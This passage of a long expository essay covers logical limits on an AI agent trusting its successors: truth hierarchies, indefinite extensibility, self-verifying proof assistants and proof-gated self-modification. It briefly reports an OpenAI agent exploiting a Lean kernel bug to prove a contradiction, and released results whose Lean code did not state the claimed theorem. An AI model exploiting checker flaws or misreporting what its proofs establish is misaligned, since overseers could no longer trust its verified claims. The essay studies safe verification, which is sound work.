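2. Yₙ also implies that Yₘ is not trueₘ for every m > n + 1. But that is what Yₙ₊₁ asserts, so Yₙ₊₁ holds.
3. This is a contradiction, so the theory proves ¬Yₙ, for each particular n.
4. From ¬Y₀ it follows that some Yₘ is trueₘ. Yet for each particular m, the theory proves that Yₘ is not trueₘ.

No interpretation of the predicates makes all these theorems true of the ordinary numbers, so the theory is unsound. If the schema also holds with n as a variable, the theory is inconsistent, because it then proves in a single sentence that no Yₘ is trueₘ, which implies Y₀.

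The post therefore adds the condition from the earlier chains, so that the schema for Trₙ applies only if ψ(n) holds, meaning that n does not code a ZFC-proof of a contradiction. But PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so steps 1 to 4 remain valid. Any other condition would fail in the same way if the theory could prove every instance of it. The post concludes that the system is unsound even if consistent, and so unlikely to be very useful.

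In a reply, Fallenstein suggests changing ψ(n) to "no number up to n codes a ZFC-proof of a contradiction" and defining T(n) as PA plus the schema

For every m ≥ n: ψ(m) → for every x: (Trₘ(⌜φ(x)⌝) ↔ φ(x))

where φ again depends only on predicates with indices above m. If ZFC had a contradiction, ψ would fail from that point on, and only finitely many predicates would matter. One could interpret those from the last to the first, as in an ordinary Tarski hierarchy, which would make T(0) consistent. The rest of the argument is the same as for Fallenstein and Christiano's chain and shows that T(0) is consistent if ZFC is.

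This repair makes a consistency proof possible but does not make the system sound. If the schema covers Yablo's sentences with m as a variable, T(0) proves that ZFC is inconsistent, because otherwise ψ(m) would hold for every m, which leads to the contradiction above. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain has the same defect.

Fallenstein also does not give a rule for deciding which levels a formula depends on when it quantifies over the index of a predicate, as Yₙ does. The formula's symbols alone do not determine this, though Fallenstein expects that a suitable rule exists. Neither author proves that T(n) can certify T(n+1). The schema supplies only T-sentences, so a soundness proof would also need general laws like those of CT. For goals that require only a consistent successor, Fallenstein and Christiano's chain is enough.

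## Speaking of every theory or language an agent might build

In the constructions so far, the parent agent could describe its successor's theory, or at least the series of theories it would come from. An agent that wants one policy for all its descendants has to make a claim about theories that nobody has written yet, some in languages that nobody has designed.

For each theory, a program lists the axioms, and each program has a code number, so arithmetic can express "for every theory" as "for every number e". Arithmetic can also express that theory e proves the sentence with code x. An agent A can therefore make general statements about what any possible successor would prove, but it runs into difficulty when it tries to add that these theorems are true.

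### Three versions of the same claim

A wants to state that every theory it might build is sound. It needs a condition that specifies which theories it might build, since some theories, such as the one whose only axiom is 0 = 1, are not sound. Suppose a formula of arithmetic expresses this condition.

If A cares only about Π1 sentences, such as "the simulated water level stays below the crest at every time step", it can use the partial truth predicate for Π1 sentences. A single sentence of arithmetic then expresses that every Π1 theorem of every theory that A might build is true. This sentence also covers theories in other languages, such as set theory, if each comes with a program that translates arithmetic into its language. The same method works for any other fixed level of complexity.

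Under the most natural condition, A might build exactly those theories that its own theory T proves sound for Π1 sentences. A can then state, but not prove, that every such theory is sound for Π1 sentences. If T proved this claim, it would prove the instance for the theory whose only axiom is 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that this theory is sound for Π1 sentences, and therefore that 0 = 1, so T would be inconsistent.

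Suppose next that A wants to cover all arithmetical theorems, however many quantifiers they contain. No formula of arithmetic expresses "theory e is sound". For any sentence φ, the theory whose only axiom is φ is sound exactly when φ is true, so such a formula would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of Tarski's theorem and Löb's. In the richer language L₁, which has the truth predicate Tr₀, one sentence covers the arithmetical theorems of every theory A might build.

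The most ambitious version covers every theorem in any language, where a language is a grammar together with an interpretation. A program can describe the grammar, but the same string may be true under one interpretation and false under another. Agent A would therefore need a predicate True(x, y), meaning that x is a true sentence of the language y. Since y could be A's own language, the liar paradox rules out such a predicate.

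Excluding A's own language does not help, because a successor might use a language M that has a truth predicate for A's language. If A's predicate covered M, A could define φ to be true when the sentence "φ is true in A's language" is true in M. That would define truth for A's language within A's language, which Tarski's theorem again rules out.

### Concepts that outgrow every description

The same pattern appears with sets and ordinals. Given any definite collection of sets, let r be the set of all those that are not members of themselves. If r were in the collection, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, so r lies outside the collection. This uses the reasoning of Russell's paradox to find a new set. Similarly, the least ordinal greater than all those in a definite collection lies outside that collection. If all the ordinals formed a definite collection, this ordinal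 would have to be greater than itself, which is the Burali-Forti paradox.

Bertrand Russell called such classes "self-reproductive" in 1906, and Dummett's notion of indefinite extensibility comes from Russell's idea. Van Atten (2026), in *On distance and proximity between Dummett and Brouwer*, finds a very similar idea in L. E. J. Brouwer's 1907 dissertation. Brouwer founded intuitionism, the view that mathematical objects are mental constructions. He called a set "denumerably unfinished" if a fixed process immediately yields further elements of the set from any countable part that one constructs. In his student notebooks, he described the theorems of mathematics as a collection that is countable but never finished.

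According to Van Atten, Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro object that Dummett's definition of indefinite extensibility is circular, because it refers to a "definite" totality of instances without explaining "definite" independently.

The word "definite" also means different things in different cases. For Gödel's theorem and for ordinal notations, a collection is definite if a program can list it. No program can list the true sentences of arithmetic, but they still form a set in set theory. Russell's argument is more general, since it shows that no set contains every set. Similarly, no set contains all languages if a language may have any interpretation. If we consider only languages that a machine could use, the only problem may be that no program can list them.

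### Dummett's reading of Gödel's theorem

Dummett introduced the notion in "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem" (1963) to defend the thesis that the meaning of an expression is its use. He held that for any theory of arithmetic we find correct, we can recognize its Gödel sentence as true although the theory does not prove it. It then seems that no system of axioms can describe everything we understand about the natural numbers, so that meaning goes beyond any description of use.

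Dummett answers that the concept of a ground for asserting something of all natural numbers is indefinitely extensible. Given any definite class of grounds, such as the proofs in S, Gödel's construction supplies another. Dummett concludes that the meaning of "natural number" is inherently vague, but that we can still describe it in terms of use, because how we extend our grounds is part of that use.

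According to Dummett, we can recognize U as true by reasoning that the axioms of S are true and its rules preserve truth, so S is consistent, and its consistency implies U. The theory CT carries out the same argument for PA.

Wright (1994), in *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*, raises a dilemma for Dummett's argument. Wright calls a proof suasive if it could rationally persuade someone undecided about its conclusion. Dummett's argument is not suasive, because anyone who doubts that S is consistent will also doubt that its axioms are all true. If a demonstration has to be suasive, we generally have no demonstration of U. If it does not, our ability to demonstrate U gives no reason to think that no systematic description captures every arithmetical truth.

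Hilary Putnam had made a related point against J. R. Lucas's claim, later taken up by Roger Penrose, that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind to be more than a machine. Putnam argued that, for a formal system S with Gödel sentence U, we can prove only "if S is consistent, then U", which S can prove too.

Wright also considers an argument for accepting U on the same terms as ordinary theorems. Every proof in S relies on S being sound, so strictly speaking a proof of P establishes only "if S is sound, then P", and we also know that if S is sound, then U. Wright replies, without claiming to settle the matter, that if S is sound, working through the proof demonstrates P, but our argument for "if S is sound, then U" still does not demonstrate U.

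Evidence from experience might fill the gap. Hartry Field suggested that most people believe set theory is consistent largely because they think someone would probably have found a contradiction by now. Wright doubts this reasoning, because we have no independent record showing that long-surviving theories are consistent. He also mentions an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes, that we may be entitled to some basic beliefs without evidence for them. A designer could rely on such an entitlement to trust arithmetic, but program A acts only on proofs.

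Wright argues that our grounds need not be indefinitely extensible, even if we can always demonstrate U. We can describe the new kind of ground once and for all: if a listable set of arithmetical truths is acceptable, so is its Gödel sentence. Only the particular lists of proofs can always be extended. A designer could give A this rule, but A would also need to know which lists are acceptable. If a program made that judgement, everything A accepted would form another list, with its own Gödel sentence.

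According to *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (Gheorghiu, 2026), Dummett largely conceded Wright's objection but replied that the principle for extending a concept can be perfectly precise even though no fixed axioms capture all the concept's instances. He also granted that definiteness comes in degrees. Whether "natural number" is indefinitely extensible therefore depends on how strict the standard is, but "ordinal number" is indefinitely extensible on any non-trivial standard. A. W. Moore, who was broadly sympathetic to Dummett, argued in 1998 that ordinary language also has many concepts whose instances no system of axioms captures, so Gödel's theorem poses no distinctive threat to the idea that meaning is use.

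Gheorghiu tries to make Dummett's idea exact by distinguishing what a theory proves from what it supports. A theory supports "for every x, φ(x)" if it supports φ(t) for every term t that names a number, even if no single proof covers them all. It supports "if φ, then ψ" if every extension of its basic rules that supports φ also supports ψ. Gheorghiu shows that PA supports □φ → φ for every φ, and so supports its own consistency. The argument relies on every term in the usual language of arithmetic naming an ordinary number, so if a term names the code of a proof, that proof is a real one, and PA supports each of its lines.

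This gives A no new grounds for action. In the usual language of arithmetic, PA supports exactly the true sentences, so no program can list them and no formula of arithmetic can pick them out. The result also depends on the language having no unused names. With an unlimited supply of them, support coincides with provability, so PA no longer supports its own consistency. Gheorghiu leaves open whether the result avoids Wright's dilemma.

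### Languages sorted into types

Russell avoided the paradox by restricting grammar. In the simple theory of types, variables of type 0 range over individuals, variables of type 1 over classes of individuals, variables of type 2 over classes of those classes, and so on. The statement "x is a member of y" is grammatical only if the type of y is one higher than that of x, so "the class of all classes that are not members of themselves" is ungrammatical. But a statement about all classes of every type is also ungrammatical, because each variable has only one type. Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, sort types into universes to avoid similar paradoxes.

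The Tarski hierarchy has the same kind of restriction. Tr₀, Tr₁ and Tr₂ are separate symbols, and A cannot replace the subscript with a variable to speak of truth at every level. A designer could add a new predicate that covers all the finite levels, but it would belong to a language above them and would not apply to that language's own sentences.

Linnebo and Rayo, in *Hierarchies Ontological and Ideological*, ask how far such a hierarchy extends. They assign each language an order, where a language of order α has variables of every type below α. A language of order 1 therefore has variables only for objects, and one of order 2 also has variables of type 1. For each language they seek a generalized semantics, which is a theory of all the interpretations the language could have.

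They assume that "everything" can mean absolutely every object. No set contains everything, so some interpretations do not correspond to any set. They cannot all be objects of some other kind either, by an argument that goes back to Georg Cantor:

1. In a language of order 1, a predicate F could apply to any objects whatever. Suppose that some object codes each possible meaning of F.
2. Consider the objects that code a meaning that does not apply to them. F could apply to exactly these objects, so some object d codes this meaning.
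3. The meaning that d codes then applies to d exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction.

A language with variables only for objects therefore cannot speak of all the meanings its predicates might have. A language of order 2 can speak of them by using variables of type 1. More generally, Linnebo and Rayo prove that no language of order α can express the generalized semantics of languages of order α, but that a language of order α + 1 can, or one of order α + 2 if α is a limit ordinal such as ω.

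Two further principles together extend the hierarchy from ordinary first-order logic to a language for every ordinal. The Principle of Semantic Optimism is that, for any language, it should be possible to give its generalized semantics in some language. This leads from each order to a higher one. The Principle of Union is that anyone who accepts languages of every order below a limit ordinal should also accept the language that combines them, which allows the hierarchy to continue past limit ordinals.

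A stronger version of Union allows us to pool any definite collection of languages. Suppose all the languages in the hierarchy formed a definite collection. We could then pool them into one language, which could not express its own semantics. Semantic Optimism implies that some other language could, and the natural way to get one is to add types. But the pool already contained every type. Linnebo and Rayo conclude that the hierarchy is open-ended, so we cannot speak of all its levels from any one of them. They acknowledge that they have not systematically defended Semantic Optimism.

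Linnebo and Rayo also quote Gödel's 1933 remark that a consistent formal system based on type theory leaves some true arithmetical sentence unproved, and that adding the next higher type makes that sentence provable. An agent that moves up a level can therefore prove new facts about numbers as well as state new claims about meaning.

### Whether all languages form a definite totality

Florio and Shapiro (2014), in *Set Theory, Type Theory, and Absolute Generality*, reply that this argument gives no new reason to think that anything is open-ended. Ordinals number the levels of the hierarchy, so the levels can be open-ended only if the ordinals are. An absolutist, their term for someone who already believes that there is a definite totality of all ordinals, will reason in the opposite direction and conclude that the languages form a definite totality too.

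The absolutist then has to limit pooling. If we could pool any languages, we could pool all of them, which contradicts Semantic Optimism. Florio and Shapiro observe that this is the Burali-Forti paradox again. An absolutist can accept pooling that applies only to sets of languages, which is harmless. To prove open-endedness, Linnebo and Rayo have to allow pooling for every definite collection, but the dispute is about which collections are definite. Cantor had a similar principle, that every definite succession of numbers without a greatest member has a next number after it. Yet he thought, at least at times, of the transfinite numbers as part of a fully determined universe.

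The reply is persuasive against the step to open-endedness, but it does not affect the theorem that no language expresses its own generalized semantics. If the absolutist is right, there is a definite totality of languages in the hierarchy, but no language in it gives the semantics of them all, so A is no better off.

Linnebo and Rayo cite Timothy Williamson's "Everything" (2003) among the works that use higher-order logic to defend unrestricted quantification. Williamson argues that people who deny that anyone can speak of absolutely everything have trouble stating their own view. If they say that our word "everything" leaves something out, they are speaking of the thing it supposedly leaves out. He avoids the contradiction about interpretations by denying that interpretations are objects and using higher-order variables to speak of them.

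If this defence succeeds, A can speak of every object, and therefore of every program. But the defence does not let A speak of every language in the sense A would need, because each higher-order variable has a fixed type and no variable ranges over interpretations of all types.

### Generality without a totality

A may still be able to make a general commitment without quantifying over all languages. For example, it could adopt the schema "whatever language I come to use, if my theory in that language proves φ, then φ." Like uniform reflection, this schema stands for many separate sentences, but no single language contains them all. Accepting the schema means being ready to accept each instance once there is a language in which to state it.

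But no single sentence expresses the whole schema, so A cannot deny it or use it as the "if" part of a conditional. A's argument for a policy might begin "if every theory my descendants use is sound, then the gates will always be safe", and A cannot state that premise with a schema. A could still use the schema to approve successors one at a time, as their languages appear, but each time A adds an instance about its present theory as an axiom, it moves to a stronger theory.

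Potentialists instead hold that we can always generate more mathematical objects, and they read "every language" as "every language anyone could introduce". *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors* (2026) develops a logic for a strict form of this view, with one operator for generating objects and another for determining truths. On the strict view, a general claim is true only if something at a stage we have already reached settles it for all later stages. The paper shows that one can remove either operator, or both, by accepting a less classical logic. It applies the analysis to a proposal inspired by Hermann Weyl, on which only definite properties can define sets. For Weyl, a property is definite roughly when classical logic holds for claims about "every" or "some" thing that has it.

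Van Atten describes a similar view in Brouwer's later work. Brouwer defined a species, his term for a collection, as a property of objects already constructed. After constructing more objects, one defines the species again by the same property, so it grows. On van Atten's reading, "every member" then means every member at every stage, past or future. A species can never be a member of itself, because its members must exist before one defines it.

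The strict view suggests that an agent base a general claim about future successors on something already fixed, such as the rule by which they will approve one another. Payor's program does this by requiring every successor to come with its own proof. But even if "every language" is read potentially, A does not get a truth predicate for every language that anyone could introduce, because A's own language is one of these and the liar argument applies as before.

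### How much generality an agent needs

By any given time, an agent and its descendants will have built only finitely many machines. For any finite set of languages, there is a further language with a truth predicate for each. If the designers knew that A's descendants would use only the levels L₀ to L₅ of the Tarski hierarchy, they could give A the language L₆. A higher language would also be enough for an infinite series of levels that a program could generate. Linnebo and Rayo call languages of infinite order a huge idealization and mention that one could limit the types to ordinals that have a notation, which are the only ones a machine could use.

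A does not know in advance which machines it will build, so it still has to speak of all the candidates. It can do this in arithmetic, because the candidates are programs and arithmetic can quantify over programs. A's difficulty arises as soon as it wants to give its successor a language at least as rich as its own, because Tarski's theorem prevents A from having a truth predicate for even that one language. The arguments about indefinite extensibility therefore add little when A is deciding about a particular successor such as B.

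A may not need to call B's sentences true. Suppose B uses a dozen concepts that A cannot express. A can still state that at every time step, the simulated water level is below the crest, whichever of A's descendants is then in control. If the simulation includes the programs of all the agents, this statement is a Π1 sentence. It covers every descendant, whatever its language, without mentioning truth, but A still has to prove it.

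Wider generality matters more when the goal may come to include things that A's language cannot express. The designers might want to protect people downstream from harm, and a later system might describe kinds of harm that A has no words for. A claim about water levels would not cover these harms, and A could not translate the new goal into arithmetic. A would have to trust its successor's judgement in a language it does not yet understand, and the schematic or potentialist reading may be the best it can do. The theorems in this section do not show how often designers would face this problem.

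### What recent theorems about growing AI systems establish

Several papers from 2026 apply results from logic to AI systems that improve or replace themselves. Moser and colleagues prove a theorem about all programs, which states that no test judges every proposed update correctly. The standard for judging an update is its performance, so the theorem doesn't need a notion of truth for the languages the updates use.

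Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, considers a series of systems whose tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution. Each system can solve every task that the previous one could. The share of tasks solved never falls and cannot exceed 1, so the gain from one system to the next must approach zero. The same is true of any bounded sequence that never decreases, and Majumdar proves it without using Gödel's, Tarski's or Löb's theorem. The systems may still come to solve nearly every task. If they solve 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of the tasks, and so on, both the gains and the share of unsolved tasks shrink to zero. A large jump can also follow a long series of small gains.

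A separate part of the paper treats each system as reasoning in a consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list. By J. Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first theorem, each such theory leaves some sentence undecided. That sentence can differ between systems, and a successor may settle the one its predecessor could not. Because a system's theory does not decide the sentence, Majumdar also infers that the whole system cannot solve the task of deciding it. This inference holds only if the system can settle sentences solely by proof in that theory. The paper's stated assumption, that the system can settle every sentence its theory decides, is not enough.

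Majumdar applies Löb's theorem to the claim "for every φ, if φ is provable, then φ". The system would need a truth predicate to state this as one sentence, and even when the instances are stated separately, Löb's theorem limits which ones it can prove.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) treats incompleteness as a source of growth. Its systems also reason in consistent theories with listable axioms and enough arithmetic for the Gödel–Rosser theorem to apply. When a system's theory cannot decide a sentence, the system may move to a successor theory that can, but the successor leaves other sentences undecided. The paper also uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. According to the abstract, a system with a fixed description, transition mechanism and initial condition cannot generate a history that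 incorporates irreducible algorithmic information.

The logical part establishes that no successor of this kind is ever complete, but not that the successors improve. If a theory leaves φ undecided, one can consistently add either φ or its negation, and one of the two is false. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that the process is fallible and needs a way to select among possible successors. They require a successor theory to be consistent and able to represent its predecessor's proofs, and they call it decisive if it settles something its predecessor could not. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" meets all these conditions as a successor to PA.

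## Proof checkers that verify themselves

Proof assistants run into the same theorems as program A. Several of their developers have tried to use a proof assistant to verify itself.

A proof assistant is a large program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, decides which proofs are valid. In HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote, the kernel has about 400 lines, and no other part of the program can create an object of the type "theorem". A program that searches for proofs can be full of mistakes without producing a false theorem, because the kernel must check every step.

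To trust what a kernel accepts, one needs two separate claims:

- The program is correct, meaning that it accepts a sentence only if the rules of its logic derive it.
- The logic is sound, meaning that whatever its rules derive is true.

The first claim is about a program and strings of symbols, and the logic can usually prove it about its own kernel. The second claim implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the logic needs an added assumption to prove it. The same limits apply to what program A at the dam can prove about B.

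Both claims have failed in practice. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) reports that some early versions of HOL, the family that includes HOL Light, allowed definitions that the logic should have ruled out. Others failed to rename variables when setting a type made two of them identical. For example, a function may take a truth value x, ignore it and return another variable that is also called x but has an unspecified type. If the program sets that type to "truth value" without renaming either variable, the two become one and the function returns its input.

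### Higher-order logic inside itself

HOL (higher-order logic) starts from two types, truth values and individuals, and has a type of functions between any two types. Its axiom of infinity states that some function from individuals to individuals gives a different result for each input but misses at least one individual, which is possible only if there are infinitely many individuals.

Harrison used HOL Light to prove two results:

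- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with a stronger axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.

The first result needs only one individual. Every type built from one individual and two truth values is finite, and HOL can construct a model from these types and check that the rules hold in it. The second result needs a universe that contains the infinite type of individuals, the larger type of all sets of individuals, the still larger type of sets of those, and so on. HOL cannot prove that such a universe exists, so Harrison added an axiom that it does. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves this axiom.

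In both results, a stronger theory proves the consistency of a weaker one, as in a tower of theories. The first result is still useful for finding bugs, because almost all the implementation errors in versions of HOL involved renaming variables, and such errors lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

A bug in HOL Light could in principle have caused it to accept a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to affect this particular proof, and that a different program, Isabelle/HOL, can recheck the proof. A more serious limitation is that Harrison verified a simplified model of the kernel, which left out the rules for making definitions.

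Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added those rules and proved that a kernel written in the programming language CakeML follows the logic. Kumar (2016) combined this work with a verified CakeML compiler to extend the guarantee beyond the source code. The later Candle project continued in this direction. Both projects state the existence of a large enough universe as an explicit premise of the soundness theorem instead of adding it as an axiom.

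*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) shows more exactly where the extra assumption becomes necessary. Plain Isabelle/HOL can prove that a core version of the logic remains consistent with all the sentences "there are at least n individuals" added, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and a finite model satisfies those. But the axiom of infinity is a single sentence that no finite model satisfies, and Benzmüller and Kirchner had to assume a universe of sets to prove it consistent. The assumption is modest by the standards of set theory, since every type in their model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers.

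An agent that reasons in HOL could therefore approve a successor that reasons in HOL without the axiom of infinity. That successor would be of limited use, because its logic is too weak to contain ordinary arithmetic.

### Why there is no type of all types

The proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use a richer logic in which types are themselves objects that have types. The simplest design would have one type of all types, which would then be a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that this leads to a contradiction. The argument adapts the Burali-Forti paradox about the ordinals:

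1. Call an ordering well-founded if it has no endless descending sequence. Let Ω be the type of all well-founded orderings of all types. Say that X is smaller than Y if one can copy X into Y, keeping its order, so that the whole copy lies below some element of Y.
2. This relation makes Ω itself a well-founded ordering. If X₀, X₁, X₂, … were an endless sequence of ever smaller orderings, copying the bounding elements back into X₀ would give an endless descending sequence inside X₀.
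3. Any well-founded ordering X is smaller than Ω. To copy X into Ω, send each element x to the ordering of the elements below x. All these orderings are smaller than X, so the copy lies below X, which is an element of Ω.
4. If there is a type of all types, then Ω is one of the types whose orderings it collects. By step 3, Ω is smaller than itself.
5. The sequence Ω, Ω, Ω, … then descends forever, which contradicts step 2.

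Lean avoids this by numbering its universes. Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that the universe at level u belongs to the universe at level u + 1. The orderings of types at one level form a type at the next, so Ω is not among the types it collects, and step 4 fails. This is a type restriction like Russell's. A Lean definition can contain a variable for the level, but each use fills in a particular level, so the definition works like a schema.

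A higher universe can model a theory that uses only lower ones. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build sets as trees. Each set consists of a type from universe n, whose elements label the branches, and a function that assigns a set to each label. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each matches some branch of the other. The type of all these trees belongs to universe n + 1, and in Lean's logic it satisfies the axioms of ZFC together with the existence of n − 1 inaccessible cardinals. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF) (2026)* uses such a type of sets, one universe up, to prove in Lean that ZF is consistent.

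In the other direction, Carneiro had earlier used inaccessible cardinals to model Lean's universes in set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) combines the two constructions to show that Lean proves exactly the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. It was already known that each theory is consistent if the other is, but that alone would give little reason to believe Lean's theorems, because ZFC with the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is also consistent if ZFC is.

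An agent that reasons in Lean's logic can prove the consistency of a successor that uses only the first ten universes, or the first million. But it cannot prove in a single theorem that the logic is consistent when restricted to any finite number of universes. Each proof uses only finitely many universes, so that theorem would establish the consistency of the whole logic.

### Verified kernels for Rocq and Lean

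The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a verified kernel. Its developers have to assume normalization, the property that every expression of the logic reduces to a simplest form after finitely many steps. A false statement has no proof in simplest form, so normalization implies that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove the consistency of its own full logic if that logic is consistent, so it cannot prove normalization either.

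Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean. In 2024 it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. Proving the checker correct was harder, because the proof needs some form of the property that every expression has essentially one type. Carneiro had found an error in an earlier proof of this property and had to list the property as a conjecture. The error did not affect the argument that Lean's logic is sound. Carneiro's 2026 version of *Lean4Lean* proves parts of the kernel correct and reports that the work exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

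AI models found more bugs that year. According to *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026), one release of Lean fixed a bug found with the help of an OpenAI model, and a later release fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

In October 2026, Lean began shipping with a checker called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the program and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming the set theory used for the model is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

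A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche accept a false proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate the checker into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. Lean4Lean was still unfinished in early December, when *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory but that nobody had published it.

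All of these projects are still subject to Gödel's theorem, but they replace trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in an assumption about sets or normalization that mathematicians have studied for decades.

### Model polymorphism

Verifying a kernel gives its users reason to rely on its theorems, but an agent approving a successor has to use such a guarantee inside its own proofs. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes software that produces theorems of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ".

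Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish outer HOL (higher-order logic), in which they reason, from inner HOL, the copy of the logic that they reason about. A soundness theorem by Kumar and colleagues shows that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. But a symbol such as "safe" could mean one thing in a model and another in outer HOL. For a given statement φ, Fallenstein and Kumar's software therefore builds a model in which each symbol in φ has its outer meaning, and proves that φ is true in that model exactly when φ holds in outer HOL. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds in outer HOL.

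To obtain the model, Fallenstein and Kumar assume in outer HOL that an inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a stronger assumption than a model of HOL needs. Proofs in inner HOL may not use this assumption, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL could not approve its own successor in the same way. With n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, an agent that reasons in outer HOL can trust proofs that assume n of them, which again gives a tower with a fixed number of levels.

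Model polymorphism replaces the fixed number with a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let L(t) say that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals (with room for the type of individuals at the bottom), and let Safe(t, v) say that version v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The first version, v₀, installs an update v only if it comes with a HOL proof of

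For every t: if L(t), then Safe(t, v)

The designer can then show that v₀ meets the same condition:

1. Safe(0, v₀) concerns only what v₀ does before any update, and ordinary program verification can establish it.
2. Suppose L(t + 1). There is then a model of inner HOL in which L(t) is true.
3. If v₀ permits an update v, HOL proves the condition for v. The condition is therefore true in this model, so Safe(t, v) is true there, and hence also outside.
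4. Every version that v₀ permits is safe for t updates, so v₀ is safe for t + 1.

The trust lost in going from L(t + 1) to L(t) matches the update already used up in going from Safe(t + 1, v₀) to Safe(t, v). The argument is an ordinary HOL proof and all versions reason in the same logic, so a new version can use it too, even if it changes the mechanism for approving updates.

The idea resembles parametric polymorphism, where the unspecified number κ drops to κ − 1 at each handover, but here the variable has a clear meaning and HOL needs no new axioms. The designer has to believe L(t) for every t to conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists often assume, is more than enough. The agent proves only the conditional statement, so it can approve its successors but cannot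 prove outright that the whole line of successors will stay safe.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the software that proves these principles and left a working self-modifying system for later. They also point out that, for many purposes, a simpler option is to require every update to keep the old approval mechanism and proof checker unchanged. The designer then needs to establish only once that they are reliable.

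### Updates that carry proofs

The proof assistant Milawa lets users replace its whole proof checker without any assumption about large cardinals. It requires a proof that the old checker could prove every sentence the new one accepts. The new checker may therefore find or verify proofs much faster, but it cannot prove anything new.

Löb's theorem does not block this method, because the requirement compares two kinds of proof and does not mention truth. The requirement says that every theorem with a new proof also has an old one, which makes it a Π2 sentence. If the original logic is 1-consistent, all its Π2 theorems are true, so no series of updates can add a theorem. But A could use this method only for successors that prove no more than A does, and A would still have no proof that acting on their theorems is safe.

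*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a more general scheme for programs that modify themselves. The scheme separates the system that changes, the proposer of each change, and the "gate" that checks it. The proposer may be a person, a search program or a language model, and must supply evidence with each change. If the gate is reliable, nobody has to trust the proposer.

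Amin's example is an interpreter for a small programming language whose programs can alter the rule for applying a function. The gate requires a proof, checked by Lean, that a change is a conservative extension, roughly one that adds new behaviour without disturbing the old. One accepted change lets a number be applied like a function, which multiplies it by its arguments, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that it preserves the old behaviour.

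The gate's own policy can change too, but only through a gate one level up. This tower of gates differs from a tower of theories because the same trusted kernel checks the proofs at every level. The system never has to prove that kernel sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. It would arise if a program could also replace the kernel with one using the same logic, and had to prove that the replacement accepts only truths.

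A conservative extension also keeps any faults in the original program. In the dam example, a verification gate that requires conservative extension could guarantee that a new controller still closes the floodgates whenever the old one did, but not that closing them was the right decision. Amin lists as an open question which systems and verification gates are incompatible in principle.

### Checking the proof instead of trusting the prover

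On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The certification did not depend on how Claude had found the proof or on whether Claude is reliable in general.

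The two communities confirmed four things:

- The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules and reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in less than half an hour. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

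The first of the four checks needs human judgement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. An agent that checks its successor's proofs faces the same risk if its formal definition of "safe" leaves something out.

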